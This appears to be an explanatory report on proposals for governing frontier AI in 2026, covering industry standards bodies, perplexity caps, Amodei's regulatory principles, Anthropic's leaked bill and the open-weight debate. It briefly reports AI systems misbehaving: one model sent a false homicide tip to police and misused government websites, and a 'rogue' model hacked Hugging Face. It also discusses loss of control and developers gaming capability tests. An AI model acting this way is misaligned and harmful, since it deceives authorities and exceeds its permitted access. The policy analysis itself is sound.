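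The planners had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself, how it would divide the work with CAISI, or who its members would be. They expected to leave Meta and many developers of open-weight models out of the first round of assessments, although a developer could be included later if one of its models reached the required level of ability. Some people in the industry feared that the founding companies would write standards that smaller competitors could not meet.

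The founders hoped to launch SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They do not appear to have launched it by the end of November.

Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) points out that FINRA works because a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. SAFA has no such supervisor. FINRA can also expel a broker from the industry, and brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to it, whereas a developer that left SAFA could go on training models.

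Competitors who agree to hold back a product may also be breaking antitrust law, even if their motive is safety. Frontier developers have described this law as the biggest obstacle to coordination. The accord appears to give them federal approval to meet and set safety standards, but Austin doubts that this protects them from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law and was already investigating several of the signatories. An administration that wants faster progress could tolerate agreements on testing but prosecute one that slowed development.

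The federal government has kept some of its authority. In October, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police and had interacted improperly with government websites. Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, which manages the government's relations with AI companies, responded that reporting such incidents and repairing the harm was "not optional" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*). The accord of three weeks earlier had created no such legal duty.

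### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

OpenAI has since proposed a joint commitment that would cover the training of models as well as their release. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested in the essay *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026) that developers agree on limits to how capable their models become and cross each limit only after reaching a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. He expects AI to help produce fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, and fears that models' abilities will then grow faster than people's capacity to supervise them.

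A shared limit needs a shared measure, and Pachocki suggested basing it partly on perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. Language models process text in units called tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a passage the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. To calculate perplexity, evaluators take the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, average the negative logarithms of those probabilities, and take the exponential of the result:

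perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) )

N is the number of tokens, and p₁ to p_N are the probabilities the model gave to the correct ones. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing each time among eight equally likely options. It would also score 8 on a two-token passage if it gave one correct token a probability of 1/2 and the other 1/32. A perfect predictor would give every correct token a probability of 1 and score 1, so a lower score is better.

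Pachocki chose this measure because new and surprising abilities tend to appear as models become better at predicting text. Perplexity also measures the result of training, so a cap on it might catch a model that became much more capable through a better method, possibly one that another AI system had discovered. A cap on computing power would miss such a model.

He also set out several weaknesses, which Mint's *What is perplexity metric* reproduces. Developers train on different data, test on different texts and divide text into tokens differently, so their scores are hard to compare. Suppose two models each give the same short passage a total probability of 1/64. If one divides the passage into two tokens and the other into three, the first has a perplexity of 8 and the second 4, although they predicted the passage equally well. Pachocki thinks developers could find fair ways to compare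 models if they were open with one another.

Perplexity also does not correspond directly to any task that people care about, so a regulator cannot tell from a score whether a model can break into a power grid. The measure also does not reflect improvements made after the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Pachocki's main example is chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers. This makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity. A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit and still produce a much more dangerous model, which is presumably why he wants other measurements as well.

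His last caveat is that nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach, except that it must be above 1 because some text is unpredictable. If the lowest possible score for some set of texts were 5, a fall from 5.2 to 5.1 would close half of the remaining gap, while a fall from 8 to 7.9 would close only a thirtieth. Pachocki expects small improvements near that score to bring larger leaps in intelligence. If he is right, evenly spaced limits would become less cautious as models improved.

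Altman supported the essay at once and argued that the companies could discuss perplexity as part of their commitment under the accord to develop standards, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. On 30 November, he and Brockman set out the wider proposal. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, than build it without keeping human control. Limits could loosen as safety methods improved, but developers would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each one. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what models were doing.

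Constantin (2026) observes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not specify where that threshold should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that exceeded it. OpenAI can reasonably reply that companies need a common measure before they can negotiate a number, and it has published its own perplexity scores as a start. The lack of a verifier is more serious. Developers normally want to show that their models are as capable as possible, but under a cap, a developer close to the limit would benefit from making its model look weaker, and it could choose test texts on which the model did badly. An independent checker would need access to the model and to texts that the developer had not selected.

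Penalties matter because a company that respected a limit without them would be at a disadvantage whenever a rival ignored it. OpenAI describes a similar disadvantage in its own post. It paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", and argues that careful companies need shared rules so that they do not fall behind.

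## The view that governments should be able to block a model

Supporters of a government veto agree with OpenAI that a careful company needs rules that also bind its rivals. They conclude that the state must write and enforce those rules, because competitors cannot force one another to hold back a profitable model. Their proposals differ on whether a regulator would have to approve every frontier model in advance, could order a company to stop after finding a danger, or would have to persuade a judge to issue that order. The choice matters most when the evidence is unclear. Under an approval system the company must show that its model is safe enough, whereas a government that needs a court order must show that the model is dangerous.

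### The case for a veto

A developer earns the revenue from a release, but most victims of an AI-assisted epidemic or an attack on a power grid would not be its customers. Courts can make a company pay for harm it has caused, which gives it a reason to be careful. But a company cannot pay more than it owns, and compensation does not help people who have died. So even executives who understand their model perfectly and report on it honestly may accept more risk than the public would. This conflict of interest remains even if developers know their models best, which is the main argument for leaving the decision to them.

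Competition makes the conflict worse, because no company can rely on a rival's promise to wait. A law that binds them all removes the fear of losing customers to a competitor by being cautious. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom and that developers had to slow down so that safety work could keep up.

Governments already hold this kind of power over other dangerous products. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration must certify a new airliner before it carries passengers, and the Food and Drug Administration must approve a new medicine before a company can sell it. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has called an equivalent agency "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where American drivers queue for licences. Fortune (2026) reports that he predicted models would wait in long queues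 for approval while China, which would not adopt the same constraints, moved ahead. The magazine responds that many industries thrive under safety regulation.

Aviation regulators, however, know what to measure. A manufacturer must show, for example, that a wing can carry one and a half times the greatest load expected in service, and do so for at least three seconds. Nobody has an equivalent test for whether a model could help someone start an epidemic. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that a federal framework OpenAI had proposed left policymakers to work out most of the measurement methods, thresholds and institutions for assessing models. Supporters of a veto can answer that an agency with legal duties and a budget would have to develop such tests, but in its first years it would block or clear models largely on judgement.

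The view has support both inside the industry and among its critics. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". Many people in these jobs own shares in their employers and could lose money if development slowed, so self-interest does not explain their signatures well, though the letter does not show what employees who did not sign believe. In June, Amodei had already called for mandatory testing and a power to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In Congress, the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte have introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would let the government halt the deployment of a dangerous model.

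### Amodei's five principles

Amodei set out a fuller plan on 30 November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes five principles for a law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. He still considers a complete halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he thinks developers must slow down enough to get through what he calls the "most treacherous stretch of the journey".

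Amodei's first principle is that companies must assess a model's risks before training it, before using it internally and before releasing it. This would close a gap, because thieves can steal an unreleased model and the company's staff may give it access to sensitive systems. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* lists alignment (whether a model behaves as its makers intend), monitoring and security among the subjects of each assessment. Companies would also have to disclose serious incidents, though they could give the most sensitive details only to evaluators or regulators.

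In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports the idea but doubts that a law could stop an unwilling company from filing an empty report. Thezvi points out that Anthropic itself wrote one safety document to comply with California law and kept its own separate policy.

The second principle is mandatory testing by government agencies or government-licensed outside organisations. Testers would look for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other areas of national security. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the authorities could block its release, as well as its training or use inside the company. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that the authorities would have to follow a clearly defined procedure.

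Under the third principle, every frontier company would give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. Amodei bases this on banking, where government supervisors examine a bank's internal records, not only what it publishes. An evaluator with this access could notice that staff had ignored a warning or that a test report had left out an unfavorable result. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised such access, but according to thezvi neither has granted it in full, partly because they want to protect trade secrets. A law requiring access could specify how much they may withhold.

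#### The waiting period

The fourth principle concerns recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and trains a better successor, which then does the same, with no human involvement. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Amodei believes models cannot yet do this but might be able to "in the near future". He proposes requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model before using it to improve later ones. The responsible agency could lengthen the wait, and work on safety and security would probably be exempt.

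Researchers could study the new model during those weeks, and the company could keep developing its successor using people and older models. The rule would therefore slow the feedback from one generation of AI to the next without stopping research. Its effect would depend heavily on how the law defined "significantly more capable". A company might avoid the wait by training a series of models, each only slightly better than the last, unless the agency also counted their combined improvement.

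Anthropic is trying a voluntary 14-day version. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly short and wants development to stop altogether. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement takes off. Waits of 14 days would then add 12 weeks, while the legal minimum of 60 to 90 days would add between one year and about a year and a half. That is a substantial delay if researchers know how to use it. But according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei puts the American lead over China at rarely more than six to twelve months, so Chinese developers might catch up in that time.

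In response, Amodei proposes combining the rules with tighter controls on chip exports and on China's remote use of data centres. He also thinks the United States can take reasonable precautions without putting itself at too great a disadvantage.

#### Thresholds set by an agency

The fifth principle would give an agency, such as the Commerce Department's CAISI, the power to set capability thresholds and the safety and security measures a model must have at each one. The agency could block the training or deployment of a model that crossed a threshold without those measures. It would only have to show that the model was too capable for its safeguards, not that it was about to cause harm. Several companies already have a similar rule in their safety frameworks, but under this principle an outside body would decide whether they had met it.

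Amodei prefers this to a limit on computing power but does not propose any thresholds. Until someone does, nobody can tell whether his plan would have delayed any model now on the market. OpenAI's proposed limits have the same gap.

He also wants federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" (quoted by thezvi), so that states could go further in most areas. Companies that obeyed the new rules would still be liable for harm they caused by not taking reasonable care.

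### What existing law allows

The European Union has come closest to having the power to block a model. Its AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Providers of these models must notify the Commission, test the models for weaknesses, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft.

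The Commission can examine a model itself and ask the provider to restrict it, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But companies do not need approval before they launch a model, and the Act does not apply to research and development before a model reaches the market, so the Commission could not stop a dangerous training run in California. A company could also obey a withdrawal order and still sell the model outside the Union.

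California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in internal use. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. When Anthropic endorsed the bill in 2025, it praised the bill for relying on disclosure rather than the prescriptive technical rules of an earlier Californian proposal. The state's attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million for a violation, but the act gives no official the power to stop a model's release.

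New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. It gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law.

| Law | Who has the main duties | What they must do | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Test models, reduce risks, report serious incidents, protect models from theft | The European Commission can seek restriction, withdrawal or recall within the Union, with fines for refusal |
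| California, SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report incidents within 15 days | Nobody under the act; a court might under its general powers |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers, with similar limits | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | Nobody under the act; a court might under its general powers |

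State courts can also order a defendant to stop conduct that endangers the public, even where no AI law applies. Nobody knows how a judge would treat a request to block a frontier model, especially one the company had not yet released.

The US has no law written to let the government block an AI model, but the government has already used export controls to interrupt access to frontier models. Anthropic had to suspend access to two of its models on 12 June 2026 because of these controls, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and access returned the next day. Congress designed export controls to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign adversaries, so they give companies few of the procedures that an AI safety law could provide.

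### Anthropic's draft federal bill

In the autumn of 2026 Politico obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately to a few congressional offices. The bill would have made a model much harder to block than Amodei's later essay suggests. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, which retells Politico's account, the government could act only against a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. The danger had to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control.

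Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would inspect the companies periodically and have 72 hours to notify the department of any imminent danger. The companies could pay the evaluators directly as long as the fee did not depend on the findings. If the department agreed that a model was dangerous, it would have to ask a judge of the federal District Court for the District of Columbia to shut the model down. Neither the department nor any other federal department, agency or officer could halt the model on its own.

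Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, examined how hard such a case would be to win. The Commerce Secretary would have to personally approve a detailed account of how the model could cause a catastrophe and when. The government would also have to prove that no less restrictive measure would work. The judge would decide afresh, without deferring to the department's expertise. An order would lapse after 45 days unless the government proved its whole case again, so it would have to win nine times to keep a model off the market for a year.

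Wiblin mainly objects that this procedure is poorly suited to a danger nobody can measure precisely. He thinks it is unclear whether even a credible 10 per cent chance of human extinction in the next year would count as "present or impending", the draft's wording. GPT-6 Astra is a less extreme example. OpenAI tightened its controls because it could not rule out a Critical capability, but a department that knew only this could hardly have told a judge how and when the model would cause a disaster.

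#### What states would lose

The draft would also preempt state law, preventing states from making or enforcing their own rules on the same subjects. States could no longer require companies to publish their safety plans and test results, obtain independent evaluations or report incidents. Wiblin concludes that this would undo most of the frontier AI laws of California, Illinois and New York.

Another clause listed states' power to halt a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, whether by "statute, regulation, order, judicial decree, or other action". The leaked text did not connect this clause to the part of the bill that overrides state law, so read literally, states would have kept the power. Wiblin thinks the clause makes sense only if the drafters meant to take it away. In that case, California could have stopped a model that its whole government feared only by persuading the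 Commerce Secretary to act.

He suggests letting state attorneys general petition the same court, so that one unwilling official could not keep a case from being heard. This would barely reduce national consistency, because one federal court would still apply a single standard.

Other readers of the draft, whose reactions thezvi collected in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, disagreed over how bad it was. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher who works on AI, called it "a pretty reasonable AI safety bill". He preferred its rules on auditors' access to information to those of the FRONTIER Act, but found it weaker on emergency shutdowns and on the government's power to write detailed rules. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, thought that passing it would leave the public less protected than existing law does. He objected in particular that the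 draft required the court to consider the harm a stop order would do to the developer, but not the harm of leaving the model running.

#### Anthropic's reply

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, described the company's draft bill as material for discussion that did not include everything the company hoped to see in law. In his statement, which thezvi reproduces in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Cimino wrote that preemption should be "scalpel-like" and compared it with federal law on nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices. The draft left states free to protect children and whistleblowers, and it preserved companies' liability under state common law. He also pointed out that some members of Congress would not support a bill unless it limited state regulation.

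This is a serious argument for a compromise, but in June Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had opposed preemption unless Congress passed a law at least as strong as the framework the company published that day. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, argued that the leaked bill failed this test because it was weaker than the framework and, in places, weaker than state laws already in force. The Decoder reported that the June framework had proposed rating evaluators and assigning them to companies so that developers could not choose the most lenient. Bullock noticed that the leaked bill did not even require evaluators to hold a government licence.

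Cimino promised to clarify that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down its own models. Wiblin replied that this still would not let a state order a shutdown. Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic could have handled the matter better but said the problem was communication.

His November essay also differs from the leaked draft in substance. Under its proposal, an agency could block a model for lacking the required safeguards, without evidence of an imminent catastrophe, and states could exceed the federal standard in most areas. Anthropic has not published a revised bill with these changes, so the draft is still the more precise record of what the company has asked Congress to enact, though the essay better reflects what its chief executive now supports.

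### Preemption and Congress

The general arguments for preempting state AI laws apply with or without Anthropic's draft. A developer sells the same model in every state, so complying with fifty sets of rules could cost it a great deal without making anyone safer. A strict law in one large state could also end up governing the whole country. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, a proposal by a former government official, would suspend several kinds of state AI law for three years. In return, frontier developers would have to disclose how they evaluate and reduce risks. People who suffered harm could still sue.

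Opponents reply that Congress may take away state laws and put little in their place. Anthropic itself took this position in 2025, when it lobbied members of Congress against a ban on state AI regulation, according to *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025). The Institute for Security and Technology saw a similar imbalance in OpenAI's federal framework, which specified the preemption of state laws in much more detail than the testing meant to justify it.

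In early December 2026, the United States had no federal law specifically empowering an agency to block frontier models. The FRONTIER Act was in the House, and Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar had drafted a bill on catastrophic risks. Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse. The Bulgarian report *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that Democrats will then take control. Democrats have mostly resisted weakening state safeguards, so supporters of broad preemption have reason to act before the handover, while opponents have reason to wait. A Democratic Congress would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

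### Whether the rules would protect incumbents

Sacks accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025). Regulatory capture means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The worry here is that established developers will help write rules they can easily afford to follow but newcomers cannot. A waiting period could also preserve the current ranking of companies by making it harder for any of them to pull ahead suddenly.

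Amodei replied in a statement that month that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers, so damaging them would make no sense. This argument is convincing about the thousands of firms that build products on Claude, but less so about the few that hope to train a rival to it. A rule that applies only at the frontier does not affect such a company while it is small, but takes effect just as it becomes a serious competitor.

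How much this matters depends on which models the law covers. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, includes the claim that Anthropic's sample legislation defined frontier models as those trained with 10²⁵ operations, while today's leading models use about 10²⁷. If so, the threshold would be a hundredth of what the leading models use and a tenth of the figure in the Californian and New York laws.

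Training costs give a rough idea of which developers might fall between these figures. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers typically get about 40 per cent of that in training. At this rate, 10²⁵ operations take nearly seven million chip-hours, which would cost about $14 million at $2 an hour. A well-funded start-up could afford that. Reaching 10²⁶ would cost ten times as much, about $140 million, and a company that can spend that on one training run can probably also pay for an audit.

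Lawmakers can avoid much of the problem by regulating large companies instead of every model above a fixed size. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommends this approach, and Hyperdimensional's proposal would measure a company's size by its annual spending on AI research and development. California combines its computing threshold with a revenue test for the same purpose. Such a test needs regular updating, but it would exempt a small company that trained a large model cheaply.

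Hot Air also complains that the outside evaluators would come from the same circle of AI safety organisations as Anthropic's founders and would share their funders and friends. Much of its evidence is insinuation about people's private lives, but few people have the skills to evaluate a frontier model, and many of them do know one another. Amodei's essay would allow evaluators to come from the government or from organisations the government licenses, which would reduce their dependence on the companies. The leaked draft lacked this protection, and Bullock expected its auditors to compete for customers by offering the cheapest and least troublesome inspections.

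A policy can benefit a company even if that is not why the company's leader supports it. According to Quartz (2026), Amodei conceded during a July 2026 dispute over open-weight models that a ban on them "would protect U.S. AI companies from competition", but denied that this was his aim. Investors did not seem to expect his November plan to hurt Anthropic, whose shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day it was published. But the rise is weak evidence of how they viewed the regulation, because the essay containing the plan also described how quickly Claude was helping Anthropic replace outside software.

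Anthropic's leaked draft bill made enforcement slow and difficult against everyone. That poorly fits the usual accusation that the company wants to burden its competitors, since a company with that aim would ask for strict rules and a regulator quick to enforce them. Thezvi infers that Anthropic feared government action against itself more than it wanted the government to be able to restrain the whole industry. Bullock suggests, more sympathetically, that a developer with enemies in the administration might reasonably distrust a broad shutdown power.

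## The view that capable models should be widely available

People who want capable AI to be widely available distrust both a developer's power to decide who may use a model and a government's power to block one. They would rather have many people hold such models than rely on a single holder to behave well. Many want developers to publish model weights. Others accept a delay before the most capable models spread but think nobody can restrict them indefinitely.

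Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, set out the academic case for this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They regard AI as a powerful but ordinary technology, like electricity or the internet, which people will adopt gradually and keep under control. They still worry about terrorism, cyberwarfare and mass surveillance, but expect these harms to come from people using AI for their own ends, not from a superintelligence that escapes control. If they are right, concentrating AI in a few hands increases the main danger, which is how people use it.

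### The benefits of wide access

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restricting capable models to a few companies creates single points of failure. When many services run on the same model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A society that relied on restricting models would also be badly prepared if someone stole one.

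Mark Zuckerberg makes a more political argument. In his August 2026 Meta essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, he proposes "balance of power as the foundation of safety". He finds it "inherently problematic" to think that safety requires "an extreme concentration of power" (quoted in Griffin and Wagner, *5 key takeaways from Mark Zuckerberg's 6,500-word manifesto on AI*).

However, a government that spies on its citizens can download a free model as easily as a dissident can, and has far more computers to run it on. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, observe that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and alter, so the risk of misuse is concentrated among well-resourced groups. These requirements make such models less useful to lone attackers, but also to ordinary people who want a counterweight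 to a state.

Wide access can also help defenders. After a rogue OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, Hugging Face had to defend itself with a Chinese open-weight model because closed models restrict cybersecurity work, according to Business Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*. The developer of a closed model could avoid this problem by giving trusted defenders a less restricted version, but an organisation without prior approval would have trouble getting it during an attack.

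Finally, outsiders can examine an open-weight model without the developer's permission. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that companies regularly retire closed models, which prevents other scientists from repeating experiments on them. But weights alone do not reveal what data a model learned from, and few developers who release weights also disclose the data.

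### Defences outside the model

If anyone can use a capable model, society has to stop harm at a later step. Narayanan and Kapoor think it should do so anyway, because a model often lacks the information to determine what a request is for. A criminal planning to steal passwords and a marketing firm might both ask a model to summarise an employee's public posts and then write the employee a friendly email. Refusing both would make the model much less useful, but helping both would assist the criminal. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training can stop the attack whether a person or a model wrote the message.

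Supporters of wide availability apply the same reasoning to biological weapons. Someone with instructions from an AI system still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so suppliers can screen orders for synthetic DNA and governments can track dangerous materials.

The two returned to the subject in 2026 with the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a response to the writer Derek Thompson. He shared their view of AI's economic effects but thought its dangers might justify preventing companies from releasing some products. They object that such a ban restricts companies that build general tools, instead of the people who misuse them, before any harm has occurred. The American government once treated encryption this way. It imposed export controls, proposed giving itself access to private messages and opened a criminal investigation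 of a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and later administrations undid most of this, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

Kapoor and Narayanan also cite a precedent closer to the present dispute, programs that search software for flaws. These programs have outperformed people for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained more from them than attackers, partly because defenders had better access to their own systems. The early internet was still painful, and teenagers could knock large shopping sites offline. Kapoor and Narayanan expect another rough transition. They think schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are at real risk, and they concede that governments have so far done little to protect them. A president can restrict a few companies with one order, whereas strengthening thousands of hospitals takes legislation,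 money and cooperation between agencies.

### Commercial interests on both sides

Meta's position on open models has changed with its fortunes. It published the weights of its Llama models for years, but in July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that it would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025). After a poor reception for Llama 4, the company turned to models it could keep private and charge for. In August 2026 it released the weights of a small model, Muse Glimmer, and promised those of a larger one. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so it can afford to give away what OpenAI and Anthropic sell. Zuckerberg's essay does not discuss this, as PPC Land notes in *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once*. Techdirt's *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (2026) supports his argument but calls him the last person anyone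 should trust to carry it out.

Jensen Huang also stands to gain a great deal from open models. They are cheaper to use, which could leave customers with more to spend on hardware such as Nvidia's chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia’s CEO Jensen Huang defends open-weight AI models* (2026). Nvidia publishes its own open models and now owns Hugging Face. In a statement to officials in Washington in December 2026, Huang said the freedom to build with AI should be "not limited to a handful of companies". Kapoor and colleagues warned in 2024 that open models were unlikely to reduce concentration in the market for computing hardware, which Nvidia dominates.

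Huang wants "rigorous evaluation and appropriate safeguards" for both open and closed models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang’s five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia’s next steps*. But the same article notes that anyone can download versions of leading Chinese models from Hugging Face with the safeguards removed. The Trump administration also told developers in August that it would not put open-weight models through its voluntary safety tests, Business Standard reported.

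In October Huang said that society should accept no cybersecurity incidents, and that better containment and monitoring of AI agents could have prevented those so far, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang says AI cyber incidents should not be tolerated*. This fits poorly with his support for open weights, because whoever downloads a model decides whether to contain or monitor it. Sam Altman, whose company sells closed models, has warned of a "coming tidal wave of cybersecurity problems" from open-source rivals.

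Closed developers profit from limits on their competitors, and Dario Amodei conceded that they would benefit from a ban on open-weight models. Hsiao (2026), in *Jensen Huang backs open-weight AI*, noted a report that OpenAI and Anthropic were lobbying for tighter controls. The academic authors have less at stake, though some have ties to the industry. Kapoor is also a fellow at Mozilla, which promotes open-source software, and his 24 co-authors on the 2024 paper included employees of Meta and Hugging Face.

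### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, a policy researcher who sat on the OpenAI board that dismissed Altman in 2023, does not sell models or chips. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she responds to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists by tracking chips, securing model weights and building in safeguards. She accepts their premise that AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier, but rejects trying to withhold such abilities indefinitely.

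Toner distinguishes between limits on the most advanced models of the day and limits on any model that reaches a fixed level of ability. Training the most advanced model takes an enormous and growing number of chips, which a government can try to track. But once someone has reached a given level of ability, the cost of reaching it again falls quickly. Toner writes that an ability that first needed a world-class computing cluster often runs on a gaming laptop a couple of years later. A terrorist needs only a model good enough for the attack, not the best one available. She compares the falling requirements to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year, until inspectors had to watch anyone with enough soil.

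Toner therefore proposes using the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its spread to cheap, widely available models, which she calls the adaptation buffer. In that time, society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare, for instance by training power grid operators, stockpiling protective equipment or screening DNA orders. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had made a similar case for reducing the harm from AI at a given level of spread, as a complement to limiting the spread.

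Suppose that on 1 January a developer finds that its newest model can break into a common type of hospital equipment, and that hospitals need twelve months to replace it. If the buffer is four months, a free model with the same ability appears on 1 May. The hospitals finish at the end of December, so attackers have eight months in which some equipment is still vulnerable:

months of exposure = installation time − buffer − head start = 12 − 4 − 0 = 8

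The head start is however long the hospitals have been working when the capability appears. If they replace equipment at a steady rate, a third of it is safe by 1 May and the rest over the following eight months. They can reduce the damage further by starting where a failure would kill the most people.

To gain time, Toner suggests that developers delay open releases and that evaluators forecast dangerous abilities earlier. If open-weight developers waited another three months, the hospitals would be exposed for five months instead of eight. A warning six months before January would, on its own, cut the eight months to two. With both, the hospitals would finish a month before the free model appeared. These figures hold only if attackers wait for the public release, and a state that stole the original model would not have to wait.

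In 2025 Toner described a lag of "months or years" between frontier models and open equivalents. In 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan put it at a few months at most. A shorter lag supports Toner's claim that long-term restriction will fail, but also makes it less likely that society can adapt in time. Toner acknowledges this danger, writing that she does not like our chances if several new threats arrive together within a few years.

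### The marginal risk test

Supporters also need a way to decide which releases are dangerous. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues proposed that researchers measure marginal risk in six steps. They tried the method on two kinds of misuse, automated searches for software flaws and fake sexual images of real people:

| Step | Searching for software flaws | Fake sexual images |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat and who would carry it out | Individual hackers, small groups or states look for flaws to exploit | Individuals and online groups target public figures or people they know |
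| 2. Describe the risk without open models | Attackers already have automated tools and need only one flaw | People already use Photoshop and face-swapping; users of one Telegram bot made over 100,000 images |
| 3. Describe existing defences | Companies use several layers of protection and pay outsiders to report flaws | Platforms can remove images |
| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | The researchers knew of no successful attacks using open models | Users can adapt open models to depict a specific person, and victims have suffered documented harm |
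| 5. Ask how easily society could defend against the added risk | Defenders can use AI too, and have better access to their own systems | Many models run on a laptop or phone, so authorities have to pursue specialised models and the images themselves |
| 6. State uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders keep access to the best tools, and the balance between attack and defence does not change dramatically | Better safeguards on future models will not affect those already in circulation |
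| Result in 2024 | Low marginal risk | Considerable marginal risk |

In steps 2 and 3, researchers can use a closed release as the baseline for an open one, instead of a world without AI, as long as they check how well the closed model's safeguards work.

Kapoor and colleagues then examined seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They concluded that none of the six showed on its own that open models had increased the risk to society, but they did not conclude that the studies were wrong.

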